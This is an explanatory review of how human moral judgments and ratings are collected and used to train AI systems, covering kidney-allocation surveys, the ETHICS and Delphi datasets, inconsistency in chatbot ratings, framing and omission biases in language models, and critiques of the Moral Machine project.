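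In other simulations, the program assumed an additive model, but the respondents made their choices differently. When they followed a short series of if-then rules about a few features, active learning was at best slightly better than random questions and sometimes worse. Active learning kept its advantage when respondents used only a few interactions between features, but lost it as the number of interactions grew. It also lost its advantage when the model left out features that respondents cared about.

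Inconsistent answers were less of a problem if they came from close calls. The Bayesian method still beat random questions when respondents had fixed weights but sometimes misjudged which of two similar options scored higher. When the weights varied from one question to the next, active learning had almost no advantage. The kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues found some signs of both, so a designer can't assume that people's inconsistency comes only from close calls.

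Keswani and colleagues suggest giving recent answers more weight if early ones are unstable, or including interactions in the model from the start. Most of these remedies require the designer to know in advance what is likely to go wrong. Choosing some questions at random is also sensible. A program that always selects the pairs its model is least certain about will rarely select a pair where the model is confident and wrong, which is where a missing interaction does the most damage. Random questions can reveal those errors, and researchers can later use the answers to test a different model.

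### When pooled weights hide opposite rules

All the comparisons above with the neural network used pooled answers, and its 42 inputs included nothing about the respondents. If two groups follow opposite rules, pooling can cancel out their answers before anyone fits a model.

Suppose half the respondents in a kidney survey favour the patient who could work longer hours, because they value that patient's contribution, and the other half favour the patient who could work less, because that patient seems worse off. When the patients are otherwise alike, each respondent follows their own rule 88% of the time, which corresponds to a weight on work hours of 2 for the first group and −2 for the second. The pooled answers split 50–50, so the pooled model gives work hours a weight of zero. A neural network trained on the same answers would also predict 50%, matching the pooled model. Yet work hours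 influenced every respondent, and a separate model for each person would be right 88% of the time.

Pooling distorts weights even when nobody disagrees about the direction. Suppose half the respondents give a feature a weight of 4 and the other half ignore it. The first half choose the favoured patient 98% of the time and the second half 50%. The pooled share is 74%, which gives a weight of about 1.05. Fitting each person separately and averaging the weights, as Noothigattu and colleagues do, gives 2, but no respondent has either weight.

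Fitting a separate model to each person doesn't always predict better than fitting one to the group. In *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*, Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues (2024) compared individual and group models of choices between kidney patients, using three learning methods on one dataset of 30 people and another of 80. The individual models were more accurate in five of the six comparisons, usually by less than two percentage points. In the sixth, the group model was more accurate, at 90.9% against 89.9%. The researchers nevertheless conclude that individual models consistently did better. The data also included details such as respondents' locations, which may have helped the group models tell people apart, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pooling people's responses.

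A third approach is to estimate how weights vary across the population. In the simulated kidney exchange that drew new weights for each arriving pair, Freedman ranked the matched patients by the preferences the program had drawn, from 1 (best) to 8 (worst). The median rank was 3.24 with varying weights, 3.66 with a single set of scores and 4.06 when every patient counted equally. This measure favours varying weights because it scores all three methods against preferences that only that method was designed to satisfy.

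Freedman's model also assumes that the weights follow a bell curve, which works when people differ by degree but not when they form two opposed camps. In the example about work hours, a bell curve with the right average and spread would place about 38% of people within one unit of zero, although nobody has a weight in that range.

To find groups with opposing views, a researcher needs enough answers from each person. The Moral Machine comparisons that Noothigattu and colleagues used come to about 14 per person, too few to estimate 22 weights reliably for each. Each participant in the two-week kidney study gave at least 300 answers, so a researcher can fit a separate model to each person and plot the weights for each feature. If the weights for work hours form one cluster on each side of zero, their average can be near zero even though the feature matters to both groups.

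## Moral judgments and ratings used to train language models

A language model trained on moral judgments takes the survey's wording as input, whereas an additive score fitted to kidney choices uses only a few numbers for each patient. If people judge a request more harshly when it mentions "ignoring alarms" than when it describes the same act in other terms, the language model can learn that difference and apply it to new cases.

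Researchers use human moral judgments to train language models in two main ways. They can train a model on short scenarios labelled "wrong" or "okay", or they can ask people to rate a chatbot's answers and train a reward model to predict the ratings. Either way, people may have to judge without a fact they need, or give an answer when they have no opinion.

### One-sentence scenarios

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released ETHICS, an early dataset of labelled scenarios, in 2020. It has more than 130,000 examples about justice, duty, virtue, wellbeing and commonsense morality, many of them only a sentence or two long. Crowdworkers wrote and labelled many of the examples, and the team discarded some that annotators disagreed on.

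Annotators who see only a short sentence have to imagine the rest of the scene. "I left my son at the shop" sounds alarming if the son is three and ordinary if he works there. If most annotators picture a toddler, they will label the sentence "wrong", and the dataset will include the label but not the assumption behind it. Discarding disputed examples makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it removes disagreements that might have revealed a missing fact.

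In 2021, a team led by the Allen Institute for AI combined ETHICS with other collections, totaling about 1.7 million judgments, and trained a model called Delphi on them. Users could type in a short description of almost any action and get a moral verdict. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) cites later research that found Delphi's principles matched liberal Western views, such as putting autonomy ahead of community and divinity.

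Talat and colleagues criticized such models in 2022. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, summarize the critique as saying that crowdworkers' judgments are an illegitimate standard because the workers don't represent everyone the system affects. Delphi's creators replied that it was a research prototype that described people's judgments, and that nobody should use it for advice. Their 2025 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence* describes Delphi more narrowly, as a system trained to predict the moral judgments of people in the United States, and acknowledges its limited cultural awareness.

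The narrower description answers part of the objection, since a prediction about Americans isn't a claim about moral truth. But it doesn't solve the problem of missing facts, because Delphi still predicts judgments of whatever scene the annotators imagined. A later system, ClarifyDelphi, asks the user a clarifying question before judging. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers that tested the moral competence of language models. Only three, including the ClarifyDelphi paper, tested whether a model can identify when it needs more information.

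A model can also do well on these datasets without judging cases as people do. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2022 study of language models with "superhuman" scores on ethics datasets. The models made basic moral errors that people rarely make, and the researchers could reverse the models' verdicts by rewording a scenario without changing its moral content.

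### When a rating isn't a preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers have worked hard on combining people's ratings of chatbot answers without first checking whether the ratings express preferences. They sort responses into four kinds:

| Kind of response | Example from the paper | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the person has no preference but answers anyway | One person rated the same polite reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
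| Constructed preference: the person forms a view on the spot, based on whatever comes to mind | One person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artifact: the task or a lapse of attention produces the answer | One person rated a reply that merely repeated the question 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
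| Genuine preference: the person has a real attitude, though it may not be settled | One person rated a chatbot's agreement with a political statement 63 and 85 | Train on it |

Developers can test an annotator's consistency by asking the same question again later, rewording it, changing the order of the options, or asking several questions about the same value. None of these tests detects a person who consistently understands the question differently from other people. An annotator who takes "helpful" to mean informative and another who takes it to mean comforting could both pass every test, and a reward model trained on their ratings would blend two different qualities.

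Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent responses in two existing datasets. In one of them, PRISM, people rate chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. They found 136 pairs of ratings in which the same person had scored answers to nearly identical prompts at least 15 points apart. The answers themselves were the same in only 65 of those pairs, and only 44 of these also came from the same model. Giving different scores to different answers isn't inconsistent, so the 44 pairs are the useful evidence.

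Scores in those 44 pairs differed by 35 points on average. The researchers classed 25 pairs as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as an unsettled but genuine preference. Because they couldn't ask the annotators, they relied mainly on their own view of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the exchange. Some of the ratings they classed as non-attitudes may have had reasons behind them. PRISM participants begin a conversation by rating up to four answers side by side, so an ordinary greeting might score lower next to a livelier one. The paper doesn't report how often people rated an identical exchange consistently, so the 44 pairs can't show how common the problem is.

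In the other dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. The researchers picked out three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent:

| Subject of the two requests | Average harm rating for each wording | Raters whose two scores differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |
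| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |

The reactor pair is the best evidence of a wording effect, because the average rating moved by 15 points. In the app pair, nearly as many people changed their rating by a lot, but in both directions, so the average stayed almost the same. Ordinary wavering could explain those changes. Nobody in PluriHarms rated an identical request twice, so there is no measure of wavering to subtract, as there was for the repeated kidney cases. A single researcher also decided which requests were equivalent, and a rater could reasonably disagree. For example, one of the app requests says "without exploiting them", while the other asks for detailed steps.

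Ghafouri and colleagues ran their own framing survey with only 15 participants and two pairs of harm prompts. The average rating moved by 17.7 points across the two pairs, and the shift was statistically significant in one of them. They also report that about 13% of participants, which would be two people, changed a rating by 15 points or more. These figures are hard to reconcile, because even if the other 13 had each moved by 10 points, those two would have had to move by nearly 70 points each to produce that average.

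### Removing inconsistent raters

According to the paper, filtering out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's harm verdict on 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points, but the details in its appendix support smaller figures. The 13.2 points is the gap in average ratings between the more consistent half of the raters, who saw more harm, and the less consistent half. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about half of that, or 6.6 points.

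To study majority verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each of the 150 PluriHarms prompts. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts (about 11%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The published figure of 18.6% is almost exactly the two counts added together, 28 out of 150, so it may include prompts whose verdict changed when the more consistent raters were left out.

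This part of the paper also measures inconsistency in a way that doesn't require anyone to contradict themselves. The researchers sorted prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each person and theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / average variance of random sets of the person's ratings of the same size

Suppose one rater gives 90 to all five prompts about self-harm. Another gives 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, because the prompts range from a question about prevention to a request for instructions. Both might give exactly the same ratings a month later. If their ratings vary about equally overall, the second rater gets a much higher ratio for distinguishing between prompts that the first rates the same. This may partly explain why people with low ratios saw more harm (a correlation of −0.65), since someone who rates everything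 in a theme near 100 has little room to vary.

Filtering can therefore remove careful raters as well as careless ones. It can also remove people who are torn. Respondents in the two-week kidney study rarely changed their answers to easy cases but often changed them on controversial ones. If a filter drops everyone who wavers on hard questions, those questions are decided by people with firm views, who aren't necessarily right. In PluriHarms, the result would be a stricter chatbot. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that filtering can discard valid responses and leave open whether it would improve a reward model.

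A fairer filter would look for inconsistency on easy items. Someone who gives an obviously broken answer a high score one day and a low score the next is probably not paying attention. But an annotator who wavers over whether a chatbot should discuss a controversial figure may be undecided, and the developer could keep both ratings and treat the question as unsettled. This filter would still need enough repeated items per annotator. The paper recommends at least 15 to 20, but if a person agrees with their earlier answer 80% of the time, an estimate from 20 items has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. A 75% cutoff would therefore exclude many reliable annotators by chance.

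### Changing the rating task

Developers can also try to prevent bad ratings by redesigning the task. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned annotators to five versions of a task of labelling tweets as hate speech or offensive language. The versions differed in details such as whether annotators made both judgments on one screen or on separate ones. The researchers then trained language models on the labels from each version. The share of tweets labelled as hateful or offensive differed considerably between versions, and so did the accuracy and predictions of the trained models. The study shows that a form's layout can affect a trained model, though labelling tweets isn't the same as judging dilemmas.

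Ghafouri and colleagues suggest replacing a broad word such as "quality" with separate ratings of accuracy, completeness and clarity. Annotators are then less likely to interpret the same label differently, although someone still has to decide how to combine the ratings. They also recommend an "unsure" option, and a choice between acceptable and unacceptable for routine exchanges such as greetings, where annotators using a 100-point scale tend to pick arbitrary numbers.

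Repeating some items would let developers check whether such changes help. In the paper's example, a project collects 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, so repeating 5% of them adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. Testing different wordings adds little cost if each annotator sees only one version, since the main expense is writing the versions, but showing the same annotators more than one version costs more.

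### Dilemmas with the relevant facts picked out

Researchers often test trained models with the same kind of short dilemma. Snoswell and colleagues found that almost all of the 69 papers they surveyed used test cases whose writers had already picked out the morally relevant facts. They compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model. Only one paper, which used text-based games, made models find the relevant facts in a stream of mostly irrelevant information.

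In the first of two experiments, Kilov and colleagues gave 12 published dilemmas to six language models and to members of the public. Each respondent had to list the morally relevant features, weigh them, give reasons, reach a conclusion and say what other information would be useful. Then 590 other people compared pairs of responses without being told which came from models. No model did significantly worse than the public on any of the five tasks, and four models did significantly better at identifying relevant features. GPT-4o had the largest lead on that task, equivalent to winning about 58% of its comparisons with human responses.

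For the second experiment, the researchers wrote 12 new cases based on unpublished stories from everyday life. They removed morally loaded language and left the important facts among irrelevant details. This time, no model was significantly better than the public at identifying relevant features, and three were significantly worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, with a score equivalent to winning about 41% of comparisons with the public. The models remained about as good as people at giving reasons and reaching a conclusion. Responses from professional philosophers did no better than the public's on any task.

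The change between the experiments fits the idea that neat dilemmas make models look better, but the second set of cases also differed in other ways. The published dilemmas may have been in the models' training data, while the new ones were not. Most judges in the first experiment lived in North America, and most in the second lived in Britain. In both experiments, the researchers chose the best of several human responses to each case but used each model's first response, which makes the models look worse. A cleaner test would present each new story in two versions, one full of everyday detail and the other cut down to the relevant facts. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones also need testing.

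Survey designers choose which facts respondents see. A respondent who is told only a patient's age, drinking habits and cancer status doesn't have to work out which facts about the patient matter. A model trained on the answers may learn how people weigh those facts, but not how they would pick them out of a hospital file.

### The wording of a test question

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared language models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. When a dilemma set a moral rule against the greater good, the models showed a stronger preference for inaction, known as omission bias, than people did. In a second study, most of the models also showed a bias towards answering "no" that people didn't show, so rewording the question could reverse the models' advice about the same action.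 An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, identifies GPT-4o as the exception. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, both biases also appeared in more natural dilemmas.

A test has to separate these two biases, because "no" often means doing nothing. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, use the example of a badly injured deer that a friend could put down. In one version, the friend waits for instructions, and in the other, the friend will go ahead unless somebody objects. The first and third questions below follow theirs, and the other two are additions that reverse the meaning of "no":

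| Question | Wants the deer put down | Always prefers doing nothing | Always says "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend is waiting: will you have the deer put down? | Yes | No | No |
| Friend is waiting: will you leave the deer alone? | No | Yes | No |
| Friend is about to act: will you stop the friend? | No | No | No |
| Friend is about to act: will you let the friend go ahead? | Yes | Yes | No |

Lee and colleagues asked eight models the equivalent of the first and third questions about 218 scenarios and counted a "no" to both as omission bias. The rate ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for the smaller of two Gemma models. But the table shows that a model that prefers inaction and a model that tends to say "no" give the same answers to those two questions, so the rates may combine both biases.

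The choice of scenarios also raises the rates. To find difficult cases, the researchers instructed a language model to answer as a follower of each of five moral theories, and kept a scenario only if at least two of the theories consistently led it to favor opposite outcomes. The average rate was about 30% in these scenarios and 12% in the ones they left out. Comparisons between models are more informative, since every model faced the same cases. Larger models in the same family had lower rates. For Llama 3.1, the rate fell from 49% to 11% as model size increased. Asking models to consider moral principles before answering also reduced the bias, but sometimes made them more likely to say "yes" to both questions, which is just as inconsistent.

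Even the labels on the options can change a model's answers. Oh and Demberg gave models Moral Machine dilemmas with the options labelled either "Case 1" and "Case 2" or "(A)" and "(B)". A small Llama 2 model answered 53% of the dilemmas differently when the labels changed, about what random choice would produce. A much larger Llama 3.1 model answered 20% differently. The models' settings included some randomness, so some answers might have differed even with the same labels.

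Oh and Demberg also found that an earlier study had distributed its options unevenly. In about 75% of the relevant dilemmas, choosing "Case 1" favoured the larger group, and the figures were similar for older people and for men. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore have seemed to favour all three groups. When they balanced the options, several of the apparent preferences disappeared. Giving models the same questions as people doesn't prevent this problem. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* used identical prompts to allow a direct comparison, but acknowledges that models may favour an option because of its position or label.

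Some changes in wording change the question, so a different answer isn't a fault. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) describes a test of six models on scenarios in which someone witnesses a crime by a stranger, acquaintance, friend or relative. When asked whether reporting the crime is right, the models nearly always answered yes. When asked whether people do report it, they answered yes much less often, especially when the culprit was close to the witness. As with "wrong" and "blameworthy", a person could consistently give both answers, so developers shouldn't merge the labels.

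### Tracing an effect to its source

If people and models show the same effect, the models may have learned it from human writing or human judgments. *A moral Turing test* reports that a scenario's framing affects models' moral reasoning much as it affects people's, perhaps even more for GPT-3.5. Omission bias could come from the same source, since people have it too. The resemblance is only suggestive, though, because later training could strengthen a tendency that was weak in the original text.

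The bias towards "no" is different, because people don't show it on the same dilemmas. Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without the training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that both biases probably arise during that training. Human ratings could still contribute, because annotators who reward cautious advice might teach a model to say "no" even if they would say "yes" when facing the dilemma themselves. Sensitivity to a label such as "(A)" more likely comes from how a model processes a prompt.

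An experiment could separate the effect of the training labels from the effect of the test wording. The developer would collect labels using two wordings of a question, train one copy of a model on each set, and test both copies with both wordings. Suppose the first copy classifies an action as acceptable 70% of the time with one test wording and 60% with the other, while the second copy does so 50% and 40% of the time. The labels then account for a difference of 20 percentage points, and the test wording for 10.

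Better surveys can reduce the 20 points but may not reduce the 10. For the 10, the developer can ask the model the same question in several ways and treat the case as undecided if the answers conflict. Developers also have to decide whether to remove an effect the model learned from people. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that human biases occur throughout language and are often useful, so developers would have to choose which ones to keep. Omission bias is a hard case because some people believe on reflection that causing harm is worse than allowing it, and for them a model that treated the two alike would be less accurate.

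## Deciding what the answers may be used for

Suppose 70% of people in a survey say that a car should spare a child rather than an elderly person. A researcher could use that figure to predict how other people will answer the same question. A transport ministry could use it to judge whether the public would accept a law that lets cars take age into account, and a manufacturer could treat it as the answer to what its cars should do. The figure may be good enough for the researcher but a poor guide for the manufacturer.

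### Three standards for the same data

Prediction is the easiest use to check. A model succeeds if it matches the answers of people who weren't in its training data, so it should reproduce their prejudices and mistakes too. The survey respondents only have to resemble the people whose answers the researcher wants to predict.

To find out what the public will accept, a ministry needs a sample that represents everyone who would live with the law, and it needs to know how strongly people object. In *The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out Problem*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan warn that ethicists could agree on the best principles for self-driving cars and still achieve nothing if many laypeople strongly disagreed. Buyers might refuse a car that could sacrifice them. If 70% mildly favour a rule and 30% would never ride in a car that follows it, a forced choice records only the 70–30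 split. Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot* lists three aims that may be incompatible: being consistent, avoiding public outrage and not discouraging buyers. A ministry should therefore analyse the answers of likely buyers separately from those of people who would only meet these cars on the street.

A manufacturer deciding what a car ought to do needs a reason to think that the public's answers are right, or that the public is entitled to settle the question even if it is wrong. Predicting those answers accurately provides neither reason. Moral Machine users chose to spare dogs over criminals, for example, and being able to predict that choice doesn't show that cars should follow it.

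### Copying or correcting framing effects

Conitzer and colleagues point out that a system meant to mirror or predict human judgments has to reproduce framing effects, while one meant to judge coherently may need to avoid them. For the disease problem, a good predictor should predict 72% support for the certain plan when the question describes outcomes as lives saved and 22% when it describes them as deaths. An adviser built the same way would recommend opposite plans to two health officials who described the same outbreak in these two ways.

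The coherent adviser has to give both officials the same recommendation, but the survey doesn't show which one. The developer could keep only the answers to one wording, but would need a reason to prefer it. Averaging the answers to both wordings would only hide the conflict. Even an adviser that always chose the gamble would be coherent, so coherence alone doesn't show which answer is right.

A ministry that wants to know what people will accept needs both figures, because newspapers may use either wording to describe the plan. It can't rely on approval that falls so far when the wording changes.

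### Whether public agreement gives permission

The bioethicist John Harris objects to deciding what cars should do by asking the public. Harris (2019), in *The Immoral Machine*, describes the Moral Machine project as an argument in four steps:

1. Researchers find out what the public prefers.
2. They claim that the public accepts these preferences, and persuade owners and manufacturers that the cars have the best solutions.
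3. They presume that the public's agreement makes the preferences morally acceptable.
4. They treat this as permission to program cars to spare or condemn people outside the car when their deaths would save the car and its occupants.

Harris argues that the project fails at every step. Better surveys could help with the first two steps, for instance by using a representative sample and letting people ask for equal treatment. They can't help with the third, because even if 90% of people agreed that cars should hit homeless people first, homeless people would have just as much reason to object.

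Harris also cites an English case from 2000 about conjoined twins. The Court of Appeal accepted necessity as a defence to what would otherwise have been an unlawful killing, but said that its judgment applied to that case alone. A car's program, by contrast, determines what will happen to strangers in crashes that haven't happened yet.

The four steps go further than the Moral Machine paper. Awad and colleagues said they aimed to measure what societies expect of machines, and they didn't claim that this gives anyone permission. Harris's description better fits the voting system of Noothigattu and colleagues, because that system uses the public's answers to choose what the car does.

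### Opinions as an answer key

The philosopher Travis LaCroix objects to a related practice, using answers to dilemmas to score how ethical a machine is. In *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, he defines a benchmark as a dataset plus a way of measuring performance on it. ImageNet, for example, contains more than 14 million labelled images, and whether a picture shows a dog is a matter of fact. A benchmark built from the Moral Machine would score a program by how closely its choices match what respondents preferred on average. LaCroix argues that this measures agreement with respondents and uses their opinions as a proxy for moral facts. In *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022), LaCroix and Sasha Luccioni argue that a useful ethics benchmark would need the morally correct decision for each case.

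LaCroix also argues that it is a category mistake to use dilemmas to check whether a machine decides correctly, because philosophers design them to have no clear solution. Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in 1967 to think about abortion, and the example helps because people have fewer fixed opinions about trolleys. Philosophers compare such cases to find out which differences change people's intuitions. They then conclude that if someone has these intuitions, a particular principle explains them.

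This argument applies less well to easy cases. Almost everyone would agree that a car should take an empty lane rather than hit five people, and a developer can reasonably use such a case to catch a badly broken program. But the developer doesn't need a survey to call that answer correct, because killing people for no benefit is wrong.

Someone who believes that there are no objective moral facts might reply that public opinion is the closest thing to ethics that anyone can measure. LaCroix accepts that, on this view, the Moral Machine data would be the right tool, but he objects that researchers often present such data as if they measured something more. A developer can address part of his complaint by reporting that a program agrees with 76% of respondents' choices, without calling it 76% ethical.

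### Knowing what the public wants without obeying it

In Behavioral Scientist's *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, members of the Moral Machine team say that nobody should turn their data directly into policy or code. They argue that experts can't serve the public interest without knowing what the public wants, and that experts who overrule the public should be ready to explain why. In 2016, Germany set up a commission to write the first ethical guidelines for self-driving cars. The commission agreed with most Moral Machine users that cars should sacrifice animals to save people, but it rejected any discrimination by age, while the users largely favoured children over elderly people. A minister who knows about this disagreement can prepare to explain the rule on age to the public.

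This is a good defence of using surveys to learn what people will accept, but it requires better data than the Moral Machine's self-selected users can provide. The team says governments would have to survey representative samples of their own citizens.

The team also suggests that policymakers could use public preferences as a tiebreaker when experts disagree. The German commission recommended programming cars to reduce the number of injuries but prohibited offsetting victims against one another, and it is hard to see how a car could always do both. If a ministry settled this with a survey, the answers would determine whom cars hit, even though the experts had narrowed the choice to two defensible rules. The survey would then have to meet the stricter standard, and the public's answers may depend most on wording when a question divides experts.

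### A repairman, a robot and its engineers

Survey designers also have to specify whose conduct people are judging. *The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026) tested how much this matters with 1,002 US adults, recruited in August 2025 to roughly match the population by age, sex and ethnicity. Everyone read about four miners on a train that has lost its brakes and steering. The train will hit a wall and kill all four unless a repairman or robot diverts it to a side rail, where it will kill another miner. Respondents said whether diverting the train was permissible and whether it should happen. One group instead judged whether the engineers could program the robot to divert it, and whether they should.

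| Who respondents judged | Permissible | Should do it |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot, with no mention of engineers | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot that the company's engineers had programmed | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Most people approved in every group, but fewer did when the description mentioned the engineers. The clearest differences are in the last column, where approval was 10.4 points lower for the programmed robot and 13.4 points lower for the engineers than for the robot described without engineers. Approval was also 4.8 and 7.8 points lower than for the repairman, but either difference could be due to chance. Chen and Xie conclude that people judged the repairman and the robot described without engineers much alike. However, their results are also compatible with approval on the "should" question being up to about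 13 points higher for that robot.

Every such robot has a programmer, so the two robot descriptions arguably contain the same facts, which would make the drop of about 10 points a framing effect. Chen and Xie suggest that mentioning the engineers may instead make people think of the decision as a rule for all future cases, or object to letting a machine make such a decision at all. If people stand by either thought on reflection, the longer description reminded them of something relevant, and a designer shouldn't correct for the drop.

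Such differences may explain some of the disagreement between the Moral Machine and Bigman and Gray, who asked about programming, but 13 points is far too small to explain all of it. A ministry that wants to predict how people will react to a crash should mention the manufacturer in its survey, because news reports will. It makes sense for a developer deciding what to program to ask about the engineers' decision, since the developer faces the same one.

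A kidney survey should say whether a doctor or a program will choose the patient, because this may affect people's answers. Chen and Xie cite research by Kneer and Viehoff on scarce resources, in which people more often wanted fairness to come before the greatest total benefit when an AI system made the decision than when a human did.

"Permissible" and "should" also need separate labels. Of the 333 people who called the diversion impermissible, 89 still said it should happen. Perhaps they thought every option was wrong and this one was the least bad.

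The study used one scenario and only American respondents. It also didn't specify whether the engineers wrote explicit rules or trained the robot on data. A model trained on survey answers would learn its behaviour from data, and people might judge engineers less strictly for behaviour learned that way.

### Correcting for ignorance, confusion and bias

A developer could try to predict what people would say under better conditions, rather than use their answers as they stand. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, describe a surgeon who learns at 3 a.m. that a kidney is available and must choose a patient within minutes. They propose training a program on the surgeon's judgments and correcting it for ignorance, confusion and bias. The surgeon would still decide, but would have a reason to reconsider if the program's answer differed. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg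 would also build such programs from public surveys, and call the method "artificial improved democracy".

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg got the idea from Thurgood Marshall, a US Supreme Court justice who argued in the 1970s that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. They cite a 1976 study as confirming his view. To measure the effect of ignorance, they suggest giving participants different amounts of information and seeing how their answers change.

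Researchers should assign the information at random. Suppose 60% of respondents who don't know how drinking affects a new kidney would give light drinkers priority, compared with 40% of those who do know. Informing everyone would not necessarily lower the figure to 40%, because the group that already knows may include more doctors, who might answer differently for other reasons. If the researchers inform a random half of those who don't know, and support in that half falls only to 55%, information explains 5 of the 20 points.

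To detect confusion, the researchers could vary whether the patients differ in three, six or nine features. If someone gives a feature great weight only when there are nine, the extra detail may have confused them. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that such confusion is hard to distinguish from a judgment that depends on context. In one of their examples, having five or ten children counts in a patient's favour, but might not if the patient was convicted of child abuse. A respondent who discounts the children only in the longer description, because only that description mentions the conviction, isn't confused. Correcting the answer would remove an interaction between the two features that the respondent endorses.

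To reduce bias, they suggest leaving out features that most people say should not count, such as race. Some bias may remain through proxies such as postal codes. The developer can look for it by comparing how often otherwise similar black and white patients receive a kidney, and then adjust the model. This requires collecting data on race, which the model isn't supposed to use. In *From public preferences to ethical policy*, Savulescu, Kahane and Gyngell (2019) also say that preferences should be screened for bias before they shape the design of self-driving cars. The result depends on who does the screening, because the public won't screen out a prejudice that most people share.

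A designer could treat framing effects similarly. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest predicting what people would say if they had seen both versions of a question. The disease adviser could use this prediction as a better basis than an average, although some people may contradict themselves even after seeing both versions. The designer also has to decide which versions mean the same thing.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg acknowledge that their suggestions are "far from conclusive" and they haven't tested all of them. A direct test would be to predict a person's corrected answer, then give that person the facts and enough time and ask again. Without such tests, designers could attribute their own opinions to the public by claiming that people would agree if they knew more. Publishing the original answers beside the corrected ones, and listing the effect of each correction separately, would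 make this easier to spot.

### Asking for reasons

Asking people to explain their choices can reveal that they read a feature as a proxy for something else, as it did in the kidney interviews. It can also reveal objections that the offered answers hide. The article in Behavioral Scientist criticizes opinion polls because they often estimate what people think without finding out why. Similarly, the Moral Machine's random variation shows which features affected people's choices, but not their reasons.

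Chen and Xie asked all their respondents to explain their answers in a sentence or two. Some objected to letting a robot make a life-or-death decision. This was the main theme for 7.6% of those who judged the first robot and 12.4% of those who judged the programmed one, though with about 250 people per group the difference could be chance. A respondent who thinks it is wrong to kill one miner to save four could give the same "no" as someone who thinks only a human should decide. A developer can address the second objection by leaving the decision to a person, but that wouldn't satisfy the first respondent.

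These explanations help researchers interpret the answers, but the study didn't test whether using them would improve a trained model. People may also misreport what influenced them. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg suggest comparing the features people say should matter with those that predict their choices. If a respondent says dependents shouldn't count but consistently favours parents, the developer can show them the pattern and ask whether they stand by their statement or their choices.

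Whoever sorts the explanations also influences the findings. Chen and Xie had a language model propose eight themes from 120 responses and classify all 1,002. They treat the results as tentative. A different set of themes could make another objection look common, so researchers should have people classify a sample independently and publish the original explanations where privacy allows.

### Deliberating in groups

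Group discussion could address several faults. Participants can ask for a missing fact, challenge someone's assumption about a patient, or point out that two wordings describe the same case. They can also reject the options and suggest another. Members of the Moral Machine team also suggest that survey results could start a public debate on questions where experts disagree.

Hospital ethics committees already discuss such cases, but Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg doubt that their judgments are always reliable. Members rarely have time to review all the information, may listen to some colleagues more than others, and can fall into groupthink. A committee of experts may also have different values from the community it serves. Discussion doesn't guarantee a usable rule either, as the German commission's conflicting recommendations show.

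These examples don't show whether deliberation would produce better training data. Researchers could test this by asking everyone for a private answer, giving everyone the same briefing, having a random half discuss the case in groups, and then asking everyone again in private. Comparing the two halves would separate the effect of discussion from the effects of the briefing and of answering a second time. They could then vary the wording of the question to see whether it had less effect on the people who had discussed the case.

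Such an experiment needs more people than an ordinary survey, because members of a group influence one another. If the groups have m members each and a share ρ of the variation in answers lies between groups, n participants provide roughly as much information as this many independent respondents:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 120 people in 12 groups of 10 and ρ = 0.2, this is 120 / 2.8, or about 43.

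Organizers choose the participants, the moderator and the briefing, and each choice can affect the result. In the kidney interviews, for example, participants often took their thresholds for waiting time from the briefing. Organizers could give different groups different briefings and moderators to measure this influence. They should also keep the private answers, because some members may have gone along with a unanimous group decision without changing their minds.
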